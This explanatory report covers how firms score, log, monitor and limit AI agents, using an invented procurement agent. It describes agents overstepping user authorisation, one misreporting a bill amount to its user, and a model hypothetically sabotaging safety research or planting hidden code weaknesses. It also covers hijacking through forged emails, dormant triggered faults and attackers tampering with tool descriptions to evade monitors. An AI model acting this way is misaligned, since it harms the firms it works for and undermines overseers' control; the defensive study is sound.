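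Liu and colleagues put a typical payment or purchasing agent in Tier 2, but some of their illustrative scores don't match the wording of their own rubric. They rate the agent's authority to act as 1, which the rubric reserves for agents that can only read or advise. They rate its memory as 2, the score for memory that lasts one session, although they describe the agent as keeping account history across sessions. A busy risk officer could also apply the rubric differently from its wording.

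Liu and colleagues let one high rating decide an agent's tier, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. This avoids AURA's problem, where averaging can hide a serious danger. But the rule separates agents poorly. Of the seven types they rate, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. A code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is in the same tier as the payment agent.

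The rule also does little to reflect improvements. If the invented firm deleted the agent's memory, the agent would still be in Tier 3 because of its payment rights. To move it out of that tier, the firm would have to remove those rights too, but the agent needs them to do its job of paying suppliers.

The three methods compare as follows:

| | AIVSS 0.8 | AURA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | One weakness in an agent | One action in its context | A whole agent |
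| Inputs | CVSS score, ten factors, threat and mitigation ratings | Scores and weights for each dimension | Twelve ratings and a level of autonomy |
| Rule | Raise the CVSS score, then reduce it for safeguards | Weighted average | Highest rating decides |
| Output | 0 to 10, in four bands | 0 to 100, with adjustable thresholds | Three tiers |
| Published support | Expert survey, and a study of raters' agreement | One sample case | Illustrative scores for seven types |

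### Arithmetic on ordered labels

Ratings such as none, partial and full are ordinal, meaning they give an order but don't measure the distance between levels. A full autonomy rating is higher than a partial one, but nobody has established that it represents twice as much autonomy. AIVSS still scores full as 1 and partial as 0.5, and this choice of values can determine which agent ranks highest.

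Suppose agent X rates partial on all ten AIVSS factors, while agent Y rates full on four and none on the other six. If partial is worth 0.5 and full is worth 1, X's sum is 5 and Y's is 4, so X looks riskier if everything else is equal. If partial were worth 0.3 instead, X's sum would be 3 and Y would look riskier. The ranking changes even though the ratings and the order of the labels stay the same.

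OWASP warns that a step from 5 to 6 in the final score doesn't represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10, so it advises users not to average scores and to treat scores in the same band as equal. That is good advice, but the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal ratings to produce those scores. The advice also makes the boundaries between bands very important, because an agent at 7.1 counts as equal to one at 8.9 but worse than one at 6.9. OWASP took the boundaries from CVSS for consistency, and there is no evidence that agents become markedly more dangerous at 7.0.

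This objection largely doesn't apply to ARC, because finding the highest rating only requires knowing which ratings are higher than others. However, ARC does assume that a 3 for sensitive data is as serious as a 3 for irreversible actions.

A decision tree also avoids the arithmetic. Koscinski and colleagues describe Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a tree that CISA uses for software flaws. The assessor answers questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. The answers lead to one of four labels, from "Track" (no action needed yet) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). OWASP is developing a version for assessing agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. A tree still depends on judgement, but anyone can see which answers led to the label.

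### Whether assessors agree

Two people can give the same system different scores even with a well-established method. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites a software flaw that scored 8.8 in one vulnerability database and 5.5 in another. The procurement agent's CVSS score would be 8.7 instead of 6.9 if an assessor rated the damage to integrity as high because the false account number redirects real money.

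Aviv and colleagues used AIVSS to rate the threats they found in Google's payment protocol for agents, and tested whether eight independent experts would arrive at the same severity bands. Even if the experts agreed fully, the test would cover only part of an assessor's job, because they rate threats that someone else has already identified. Assessors at an ordinary company would also have to find out what the agent can do.

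*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a test of a different rubric, in which two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Of their 30 pairs of ratings, 60% matched exactly and 96.7% were within one level. The assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a control but no file or setting proved it was in force. AIVSS assessors face the same question when they decide whether safeguards are partial or strong, and that choice can change a score by more than a point.

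Assessors can also agree partly by chance. Two assessors who rate nearly every agent High will usually agree, however little thought they give it. Some statistics correct for this, but *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported none of them. On a corrected scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement in the test of security controls was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the statistic penalised large disagreements.

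### What the scores predict

Assessors could always agree on ratings and still be wrong. Nobody has yet shown that agents with high AIVSS, AURA or ARC ratings cause more incidents than agents with low ones, and this would be difficult to study because firms seldom publish incidents.

OWASP's experts rank the risks in a different order from the scores in its worked examples. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten types of risk that AIVSS covers. They put manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe and cascading failures near the bottom. In the worked examples, manipulation of goals has the lowest score of the ten, 7.1, while cascading failures score 9.4. This may be partly because each example covers a single scenario, whereas the contributors ranked whole categories. All ten examples are rated High or Critical, so they give little idea of what a low-risk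 agent looks like.

There is more evidence about scores for ordinary software flaws. Koscinski and colleagues applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found that the systems barely agreed, even about which flaws were the most urgent. CVSS did tend to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System is designed to forecast exploitation, but fewer than 20% of the flaws that the US government later confirmed as exploited had ever received a forecast above 50% beforehand. Since a crude severity score can contain some useful information and a system built to predict can fail, only a comparison with real incidents could establish whether a score for agents is informative.

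### The case for a rough ranking

Defenders of these scores can reply that a company has to rank its agents somehow. Without a shared method, attention may go to the agent with the most worried manager or the one that appeared in the news. With a rubric, the company at least asks the same questions about every agent, and some of the answers are useful apart from the score. The company may not have known, for example, that its agent keeps notes forever or runs with someone else's password.

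This is a good argument for using a score to decide which agents to examine first, because the firm can correct a wrong order later. It is a much weaker argument for using a score to approve an agent, because a mistake could put a dangerous agent into use without further examination. The firm should also keep the ratings behind each score, so that a reviewer can see whether a 7.1 comes from the flaw, the agent's memory or an optimistic view of the safeguards.

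Rankings can still be biased, because neither AIVSS nor ARC includes a rating for the amount of money at stake. If the invented firm raised the payment limit from $10,000 to $1 million, an assessor could reasonably leave every rating unchanged, even though a single mistake could now cost a hundred times as much.

### Expected loss

Some organisations estimate risk in money instead. The expected loss per year is the number of harmful events expected in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. One well-known method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), breaks down the frequency of losses into how often a threat acts and how often it succeeds. Analysts normally enter ranges rather than single figures.

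Expected loss avoids the problems of ordinal ratings. A loss of $20,000 is twice a loss of $10,000, and a finance manager can compare either figure with the price of a safeguard. The numbers are hard to find, especially the frequency, because public incident reports don't show how often incidents occur.

For the forged bank details, the invented firm might start with these ranges:

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
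|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| Loss per success | $8,400 | $252,000 | 30 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$17** | **$2.5 million** | **150,000** |

The true figure is unlikely to be at either end of the range, because all three quantities would have to be at their extremes together. The firm would surely change something after the first few frauds. Even so, the range is too wide to be much use, and most of the width comes from frequency. The first two rows together give between one successful fraud in 500 years and ten a year, a 5,000-fold difference.

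If the firm knew that each fraud would cost exactly $50,000, its expected loss could still be anywhere from $100 to $500,000 a year. If it knew that one fraud would succeed every ten years, but not how much it would cost, the range would be only $840 to $25,200 a year. An assessor with an extra day should therefore use it to estimate the frequency of frauds rather than refine the cost of each one.

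But a firm may not need a precise frequency. Suppose a rule in the payment system that blocks unconfirmed accounts would cost $2,000 a year to run and prevent nearly all of these frauds. At $50,000 per fraud, the rule pays for itself if it prevents more than one every 25 years. Even with only two attempts a year, it would do that if more than 2% of them would otherwise succeed. The firm can't know how many attempts it will face next year, but it can send its agent a few hundred forged emails in a simulation and see whether the agent accepts more than 2% of them.

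## Measuring risk while an agent is running

Suppose the invented firm tests its procurement agent in March and deploys it in April. By September, the vendor has updated the model, the firm has taken on 40 new suppliers, the agent's memory holds hundreds of new notes, and managers have started asking it to negotiate discounts. The March results are poor evidence of how the agent will handle any of these changes.

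The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to give a new agent little access and autonomy at first, keep evaluating it in use, and expand or reduce its access based on the results.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that behaves correctly in every evaluation and goes wrong only in deployment. Long-term monitoring may reveal the fault if it is a gradual drift, but a dormant fault leaves nothing unusual in the log until something triggers it. Even then, according to the survey, nobody could tell the triggered behaviour from normal behaviour without knowing the trigger. That is too pessimistic for payments, because a clerk can find a bad payment by checking it against the accounts that suppliers have confirmed, without knowing what caused it.

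### Connecting an action to a request

When something goes wrong, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, and in response to what. For the $8,400 that the procurement agent paid to a fraudster, a useful record would look like this:

| What to record | Entry | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Procurement agent, with its model and software versions | Whether the trouble began with an update |
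| Person or instruction behind the job | Standing instruction to pay supplier invoices | No employee asked for this payment |
| Job number | The same number on every tool call in the job | The change of bank details and the payment belong together |
| Material the agent read | An email, a contract, a vendor record | The new account number came from the email |
| Tool calls and results | New account saved, $8,400 paid to it | Where the money went |
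| Authority used | The $10,000 limit, with no human approval | Which rule let the payment through |

The joint guidance recommends that operators also monitor the agent's use of memory, its internal reasoning and any change to its identity or privileges. If one agent delegates work to another, the agencies want a record of the whole chain of grants. Notes in memory also need a record of where they came from, because otherwise an investigator could trace a June payment to a note but not to the April email that the note was based on.

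An agent's account of its own reasoning is the least reliable part of such a log, as the Replit case showed. The agencies suggest checking that account against system logs from independent sources and flagging cases where the agent's actions differ from its stated intention. They also warn that the monitoring system may not cover every tool. For example, the firm sees only the inputs and outputs of the procurement agent's currency converter.

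A complete log can be too long to use. At each step, the scaffolding normally resends the model everything from the earlier steps. Suppose an agent processes a routine invoice in six steps, each adding 2,000 words. If the log stores the full input every time, it holds 2,000 words for the first step, 4,000 for the second and so on. The total is 42,000 words, of which 30,000 are repeats. Over 5,000 invoices a year, that makes 210 million words, in which a forged account number would take up one line. Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it would cut the total to 60 million words, still far more than anyone will read.

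A log covers only the agents that the firm knows about, and an employee may install one without telling the firm and run it under their own account. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for unsanctioned agents on company computers. The detector was evaluated on the first author's workstation, so the results can't show how many false alarms it would raise at a company with hundreds of varied machines.

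### Behavioural baselines

Since nobody can read the whole log, security teams use software to pick out unusual activity. For employees, the software builds a behavioural baseline, a record of each person's normal activity, and flags departures from it. Suppose a purchasing clerk opens an average of about 20 contracts a day, with a standard deviation of 5. The software commonly raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, which here is 35 contracts. It would flag the clerk for opening and copying 200 contracts in one day before leaving for a competitor.

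This works less well in practice than the example suggests. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, points out that each person's normal behaviour changes over time, so analysts who understand the organisation have to keep adjusting the models. Telling a malicious action from an unusual but legitimate one also requires knowing the person's role, current task and data. Both rules and learned models therefore produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

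An agent's normal work varies more than a clerk's. Suppose the procurement agent opens 40 contracts on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth a manager asks for a price review and it opens all 300. Its average is 66 contracts a day and the standard deviation is 78, so a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 300. The agent could open every contract in the store on a day with no price review without triggering an alert. A separate baseline for each kind of job would fix this example, but the software would need a reliable way to tell which job the agent was doing.

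Harmful work may also be ordinary in size. In the forged bank details case, the agent makes seven tool calls, compared with six for a routine invoice, and the payment is for a typical amount to a long-standing supplier.

Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, still favoured this approach, known as anomaly detection. One called it the best available way to find threats that nobody has seen before, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. Interviewees also said that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where human-written descriptions of known attacks have historically done better. This is a reason for the firm to use both methods, with a specific rule to detect payments to unconfirmed accounts, a risk it already fears, and a baseline to detect problems it has not anticipated.

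### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

- It raises 9.9 true alerts on average, which is 99% of 10.
- It raises about 1,000 false ones, which is 0.1% of 999,990.
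- About 1% of the alerts are therefore real (9.9 out of 1,010).

In general, if a share *h* of actions is harmful, the detector catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are real is

*hd* ÷ [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

Perfect detection (*d* = 100%) would hardly change the result, since only 10 of the 1,010 alerts would be real. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless actions.

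At five minutes per alert, reviewing 1,010 alerts a day takes 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten analysts. Of every 100 alerts, 99 would be false alarms, so the analysts would probably start to close them without much thought.

An alert that is real 1% of the time is still useful. If the analysts instead examined 1,010 random actions a day, they would find a harmful one about once every 99 days, so the detector makes their search almost 1,000 times as productive.

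The invented firm has a much easier task because it is small. Its agent makes about 30,000 tool calls a year, so the same detector would raise about 30 false alarms a year. If it also caught five real incidents, only one alert in seven would be real, but a clerk could easily investigate all of them.

### Detection rates on real and simulated activity

The 99% and 0.1% above are invented, and measured results are worse. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares detection methods on simulated company logs, which include attacks through employees' accounts, accounts used by software, and running programs, as well as harmless events that look like attacks. Signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures found nothing and behavioural baselines found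 7%. The best method, which combines several signals and gives more weight to rare ones, found 49%. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms. Because the logs simulate general company activity, these rates may not carry over to a procurement agent.

Some detectors monitor agents specifically. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that look for explicit signals, such as a jump in activity, from those that interpret a whole run in light of the task's goal.

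*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) takes the explicit approach, tracking more than ten metrics and looking for unusual combinations of them. The researchers planted four problems in simulated work, including sudden jumps in tool use and agents that departed from their specification. They also used two weeks of logs from a production assistant, containing 8,400 events. That is enough to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms, but far too few to measure how well it detects rare harm. If ten actions per million were harmful, 8,400 events would contain an average of 0.08 harmful actions.

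Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on real agent activity. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews riskier actions before they happen and blocks those the user has not authorised. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the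 agent overwrite the project's history.

A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true miss rate for actions of this kind could be roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect.

At those rates, the large company with a million actions a day would get about eight true alerts and 4,000 false ones. Anthropic keeps this manageable by sending most blocks back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

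*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) compared auto mode's reviewer with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an engineer at work. However, Anthropic also found that ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, so the gap is probably real even if the study exaggerates it.

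BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. The test used four routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage the agent could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions labelled harmful, or 81%, and blocked 20% of the harmless ones.

Incomplete coverage explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. According to the summary's figures, 51 of the harmful actions never reached the reviewer, because the product lets some types of action through without review. But the reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 that did reach it, probably in part because the scenarios were built to be difficult. More than half of the actions in the test were harmful, a much higher share than in a real office.

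It is hard to estimate how much harm is taking place without knowing what share of harmful actions the detector catches. Suppose a company confirms eight harmful actions from a month of alerts. The true total is about ten if its detector catches 83% of them, but about 42 if it catches 19%. The company can narrow the range by planting harmless test cases among the agent's work, such as an invoice with a staged error, and counting how many the detector finds.

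### Risk as a budget

Detectors like these classify individual actions. Quantitative risk-based access control instead assigns a risk value to each access, keeps a running total, and intervenes when the total passes a limit. It works like an expense budget, which an employee can spend without asking until it runs out.

The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The government classified each document by the damage its disclosure could cause, under a system that The Washington Times (2004) traced to the 1940s. JASON wanted access decisions to depend on "transactional risk", the chance that a particular use of the document would compromise it. For example, letting a cleared official read a secret document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy, but the older system treats both alike because the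 document is the same.

Du and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University note that few organisations adopted the idea, and suggest that ordinary access rules worked well enough for people. Their RATION framework, from October 2026, applies the idea to agents. It counts several simple quantities separately instead of calculating a single risk score.

### How RATION works

Suppose the finance manager tells the procurement agent to pay the pump supplier's latest invoice and to spend no more than $9,000 in total. RATION would handle the job like this:

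1. A language model called the Provisioner reads the request and extracts the explicit limits. Here, the payee must be the pump supplier and the payments must not exceed $9,000 altogether.
2. The Provisioner also decides what kind of job this is, in this case an invoice payment. RATION has already studied past harmless jobs of that kind and listed the tools they used.
3. From the same records, RATION has set a threshold for each of three quantities: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past jobs. With 200 jobs on record, RATION sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the 190th value. Suppose that is ten calls in all, of which five may change data or contact someone.
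4. During the job, an ordinary program called the Risk Monitor checks every tool call before it goes ahead. If the agent has paid $8,400 and tries to pay it again, the total would reach $16,800, so the monitor blocks the second payment and tells the agent which rule it broke. It also blocks any tool that is not on the list.
5. If the agent attempts an eleventh call, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. The threshold then rises to 1.5 times its old value, from 10 to 15, so that the agent doesn't get the same prompt at every further step.

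The explicit limits are therefore strict, while passing a threshold based on past jobs only prompts the agent to reconsider. After three prompts, the threshold in this example would be almost 34 calls. Du and colleagues designed this for tests with no person present, and expect a real deployment to ask the user what to do when the agent breaks a rule. The firm could also add a fixed ceiling.

By definition, about 5% of harmless jobs exceed each threshold. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one. At 5,000 invoices a year, that is 250 to 750 interruptions. Setting the thresholds at the 99th percentile would reduce this to 50 to 150. The interruptions are a small burden if the agent only has to reconsider, but a larger one if the finance manager has to answer each of them.

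### What RATION achieved

Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap and three other benchmarks of hijacking by planted instructions. The figures show the results without RATION and then with it:

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
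| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The agents did slightly less of their ordinary work on three of the four benchmarks. The largest drop, five points on AgentDyn, is well within the margin of error. In one part of DTap, the agent with RATION also processed a third more text, which makes it more expensive to run. A rival defence that restricts the agent to a few tools chosen in advance reduced attacks on DTap further, to 11.2%, but utility under attack fell to 27.3%.

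DTap is the most informative of the four. Du and colleagues ran the other three on an older model, GPT-4.1, partly because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all the attacks in AgentDyn and AgentDojo even without a defence. RATION's benefit on DTap also varied by type of work. It reduced attack success from 32.8% to 10.3% in finance tasks but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made no real difference in office workflows.

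Explicit limits accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, limits on single calls cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals cut it to 9.1%. The list of tools then brought it to 5.9%, and the thresholds from past jobs to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds didn't reduce attacks at all. Du and colleagues added the controls in that order, so the thresholds could only stop attacks that the earlier controls had missed. Still, a firm that can't collect a good history could get much of the benefit from limits that its managers write into their requests.

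RATION may also help when there is no attacker. In one small test, a web page that the agent needed was missing, and the agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, typically searching parts of the site that the user had not asked it to search. With RATION, it did so in none of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of unsafe behavior with RATION could still be as high as 22%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

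Du and colleagues also let automated attackers study RATION and refine their attacks over as many as 200 runs per task. This raised the attacks' success rate in the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successes depended on tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the descriptions from a trusted copy before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. A firm that uses such a monitor should therefore protect those descriptions as carefully as the monitor itself.

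### What running totals leave open

One harmful action can fit within every limit. In the example with the forged bank details, the agent makes seven calls, below the threshold of ten, and four of them change data or contact someone, below the threshold of five. The explicit limits don't help either, because the manager named the right supplier and only the account on file is false.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that RATION counts only a few general quantities and that each field needs its own rules, which take specialist knowledge to find and check. For this firm, the most valuable of these rules blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts and requires no counting.

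RATION also checks only what an agent does, not what it writes to its user. In one of the attacks, an agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80. RATION would likewise miss a wrong amount in a summary for the finance manager.

The thresholds depend on a history of harmless jobs. Du and colleagues knew that the past runs in their experiments contained no attacks because they had produced those runs themselves, but a firm can't be sure of this about its own logs. Suppose that 12 of the firm's 200 past invoice jobs were undetected frauds, each with more tool calls than any honest job. The 190th value is then one of the frauds, and the monitor accepts fraud of that size as normal. With eight frauds, the 190th value is an honest job, but at about the 99th percentile of honest jobs instead of the 95th. The list of permitted tools is even easier to corrupt, because a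 tool is added if it was used in a single past job.

Learned baselines in network security have a similar weakness. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls it "baseline normalisation" and notes that some automated programs run quietly and steadily for long periods, so there is never a sharp change to detect. Before the invented firm sets limits from its history, a clerk should check the past payments against accounts that suppliers have confirmed, and remove any job that doesn't match.

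A new kind of task has no history from which to set thresholds. RATION puts a request that fits no known category into a fallback group, which permits every tool and uses the highest thresholds found in any category. This keeps the agent useful, but it applies the loosest limits to the jobs the firm understands least. For an agent that can spend money, it would be safer to have a person approve the first 20 or so jobs of any new kind and to set the thresholds from those. A new model version may need the same treatment, because it could take more or fewer steps than the old one to do the same job.

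Synthetic request histories can partly substitute for real ones. When Du and colleagues used them to set the thresholds, attack success changed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks. But on ASB, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to about 48%, apparently because the synthetic requests didn't represent the real work well enough.

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the people who use it. The cyber agencies include users' prompts among the things to watch, and prompts can contain more than instructions for the agent. An employee might mention an illness when asking the agent to reschedule a delivery, or complain about a manager while drafting an email. The agencies also point out that agent systems attract attackers because they gather users' prompts and company data in one place, and a complete log also gathers this information in one place.

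Running totals have an advantage here because they require only counts and amounts, which the firm could keep for years. It could delete the full text of prompts after a few weeks and let investigators open the text only after an alert. Deleting text would lose some evidence. If the firm does so after 30 days, an investigator looking into a June payment won't find the April email behind it. The firm could compromise by keeping suppliers' emails longer than employees' prompts, since the forged account numbers come from outside.

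## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The invented firm now has test results, a risk score, several months of logs and a map of what its procurement agent can reach. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to state in their policies who owns the risk from an agent. At this firm, the owner should be the finance manager or the managing director, because an assessor can estimate a loss but has no authority to accept one on the firm's behalf.

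### Sorting the agent's actions

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards accordingly. They give no formula for combining the three, but the firm can find evidence for each. The access map shows how much harm an action could do once other people and systems have acted on it. Tests and logs give a rough likelihood. To judge reversibility, the firm has to ask its bank how long after a payment it can still recall the money, and try restoring a deleted vendor record from a backup. The risk score doesn't help here because it rates the agent or a weakness as a whole, rather than individual actions.

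| Action | Impact | Likelihood of harm | Reversible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and that supplier's contract | Low | Low | Nothing to reverse | Runs freely |
| Send a standard payment confirmation | Low | Low | No | Runs freely |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to $10,000 to a confirmed account | Moderate | Low | Usually, since a real supplier can refund it | Runs freely, within a daily total |
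| Record a new delivery date | Moderate | Moderate | Until the stock-control agent orders more parts | Needs approval if it would trigger an order |
| Pay an invoice that is disputed or doesn't match the contract | Moderate | Moderate | Sometimes | Needs approval |
| Write a supplier an email in its own words | Moderate | Moderate | No | Needs approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details or phone number | High | Low | Rarely, once money has gone out | Withheld |
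| Delete vendor records or backups | High | Low | Only from a copy the agent can't reach | Withheld |

The agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action beforehand, however unlikely the harm. For bank details, the firm goes further and removes the agent's permission to change them. Its suppliers change banks about 40 times a year, so a clerk can phone each supplier, on a number the agent can't edit, and then enter the change. The agent can still tell the clerk when an email asks for a change.

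The joint guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise the model might treat a change as routine because a forged email described it that way. The firm therefore puts its rules in the payment system, the vendor database and the mail server. When no rule covers a case, the agent should stop and pass the job to a person, which the agencies recommend as the default.

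### Comparing the remaining loss with the benefit

Suppose the firm expects ten serious attempts a year at each of three goals. Its hijacking tests gave a success rate for each, and its access map gave a loss:

| Attacker's goal | Success rate | Loss | Expected yearly loss before the new rules | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a supplier's bank details | 1% | $252,000 | $25,200 | $0 |
| Obtain a competitor's prices | 4% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
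| Get a false invoice paid | 2% | $8,400 | $1,680 | $1,680 |
| **Total** | | | **$34,880** | **$5,680** |

The risk from the first goal drops to zero because the agent can no longer edit bank details. A fraudster might still fool the clerk, but the firm would face that risk even without an agent. The risk from the second falls by half, assuming the finance manager spots half of the leaks when approving emails. The risk from the third stays the same because a dishonest supplier with a confirmed account can still send a false invoice.

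If the agent saves six minutes on each of 5,000 invoices, it saves 500 hours a year, worth $20,000 at $40 an hour. The expected loss under the old permissions was more than $20,000. The new rules take up about 20 hours of staff time, worth $800, so the firm gains $19,200 against an expected loss of $5,680.

The number of attempts is a guess, but the firm can calculate how high it would have to be for the agent to stop paying for itself. One attempt at each goal now costs $568 on average, so the break-even point is about 34 attempts a year at each goal. Monitoring can show whether the actual number is close to that, though it will miss some attempts.

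An acceptable average loss can also include a rare loss that would ruin the firm. The worst case used to be 60 payments of $10,000 to a criminal before anyone reconciled the books. Now that the payment system accepts only confirmed accounts, a malfunctioning agent would send the money to real suppliers, and most of them would return it.

The calculation covers only the firm's own money. If the agent reveals supplier A's confidential price to a rival, A bears part of the harm and had no say in the decision. The firm should give that some weight even if A never finds out.

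### When to assess the agent again

The decision applies to the agent as the firm tested it. Some changes affect only part of the evidence, so the firm doesn't have to start from nothing each time:

| Change | What goes out of date | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the old one | All test results, and any limits drawn from past jobs | Hijacking tests and tests without an attacker |
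| New tool | The access map | A check of the tool against every existing permission, and attacks planted in its output |
| New data source | The list of people who can put text in front of the agent | Hijacking tests through that source |
| New permission or higher limit | The loss estimates | The map, the sums above and the sorting of actions |
| Another agent starts to rely on its records | The map of effective reach | A check of what the other agent does with them |

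A bad payment, or a serious incident at another company that uses the same model, should also trigger a new assessment. Approval should expire after perhaps six months in any case, because an agent's memory and list of suppliers grow a little every day and no single addition seems big enough to prompt a reassessment.

The agencies recommend that operators restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and that developers make it possible to return to an earlier version. The firm could suspend the agent's permission to make payments but let it keep reading and drafting while the firm investigates.

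### Low-risk tasks or wide access

The agencies' general advice is stricter than this plan. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start them with little access, and widen it in stages. They recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool could do the job, or whether the organisation needs the process at all.

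Many agents already have much more access than that, as Microsoft's Copilot and Replit's agent did. The agencies write that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, though they give no figures.

The best reason for starting small is that early mistakes cost little and provide evidence. The procurement agent could begin by drafting payments for a clerk to release, then pay invoices of up to $1,000 on its own, and later up to $10,000. After 300 invoices without an error, the firm could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%, if later invoices resembled the earlier ones. At 5,000 invoices a year, that would take about three weeks. The same confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would require 3,000 invoices without an error, or about seven months.

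Delay also costs money. If checking every draft cancels the agent's savings, the three-week stage costs the firm $1,200 and the seven-month stage costs $12,000. The shorter stage is clearly worthwhile, but the longer one is harder to justify for payments that a supplier would refund. In other work, waiting can be dangerous. An organisation that doesn't let agents apply security patches, because the work is sensitive, may leave known vulnerabilities open for longer. People also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the agent and the clerk who would otherwise do the job.

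The agent could pay 3,000 honest invoices correctly without encountering a competent fraudster, so that record is little evidence of how it would handle forged ones. The firm should not give it access to bank details on that basis. For actions that an outsider might want to trigger, the firm should widen access only after testing whether the agent can be hijacked.

People often approve requests by habit, as Anthropic's paid testers did, so human approval does not reliably make wide access safe. If the finance manager had to approve all 5,000 invoices, she or he would see about 20 every working day. Under the sorted plan, the manager sees perhaps six emails a week and has time to read them.

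The firm can measure what share of leaks the manager catches by adding a few staged ones to the queue. If the manager catches only one in five, the expected loss from leaked prices is $6,400 a year, not $4,000.

The agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk work is not quite absolute, because the same guidance has a rule for approving high-stakes actions, which would otherwise be unnecessary. One sensible reading is that the low-risk test applies to what an agent does alone. Paying a matching invoice to a confirmed account could then pass the test, but changing bank details could not. The agencies might still object to the agent's access to confidential contracts, and the firm would have to answer that limiting the agent to one supplier's contract at a time makes a leak less likely.

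### Anthropic's case that its own agents pose a low risk

Developers face the same decision with much more at stake. In a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger that a model with extensive access inside an organisation might, without being told to, tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify safety research or plant a hidden weakness in code to help a future model.

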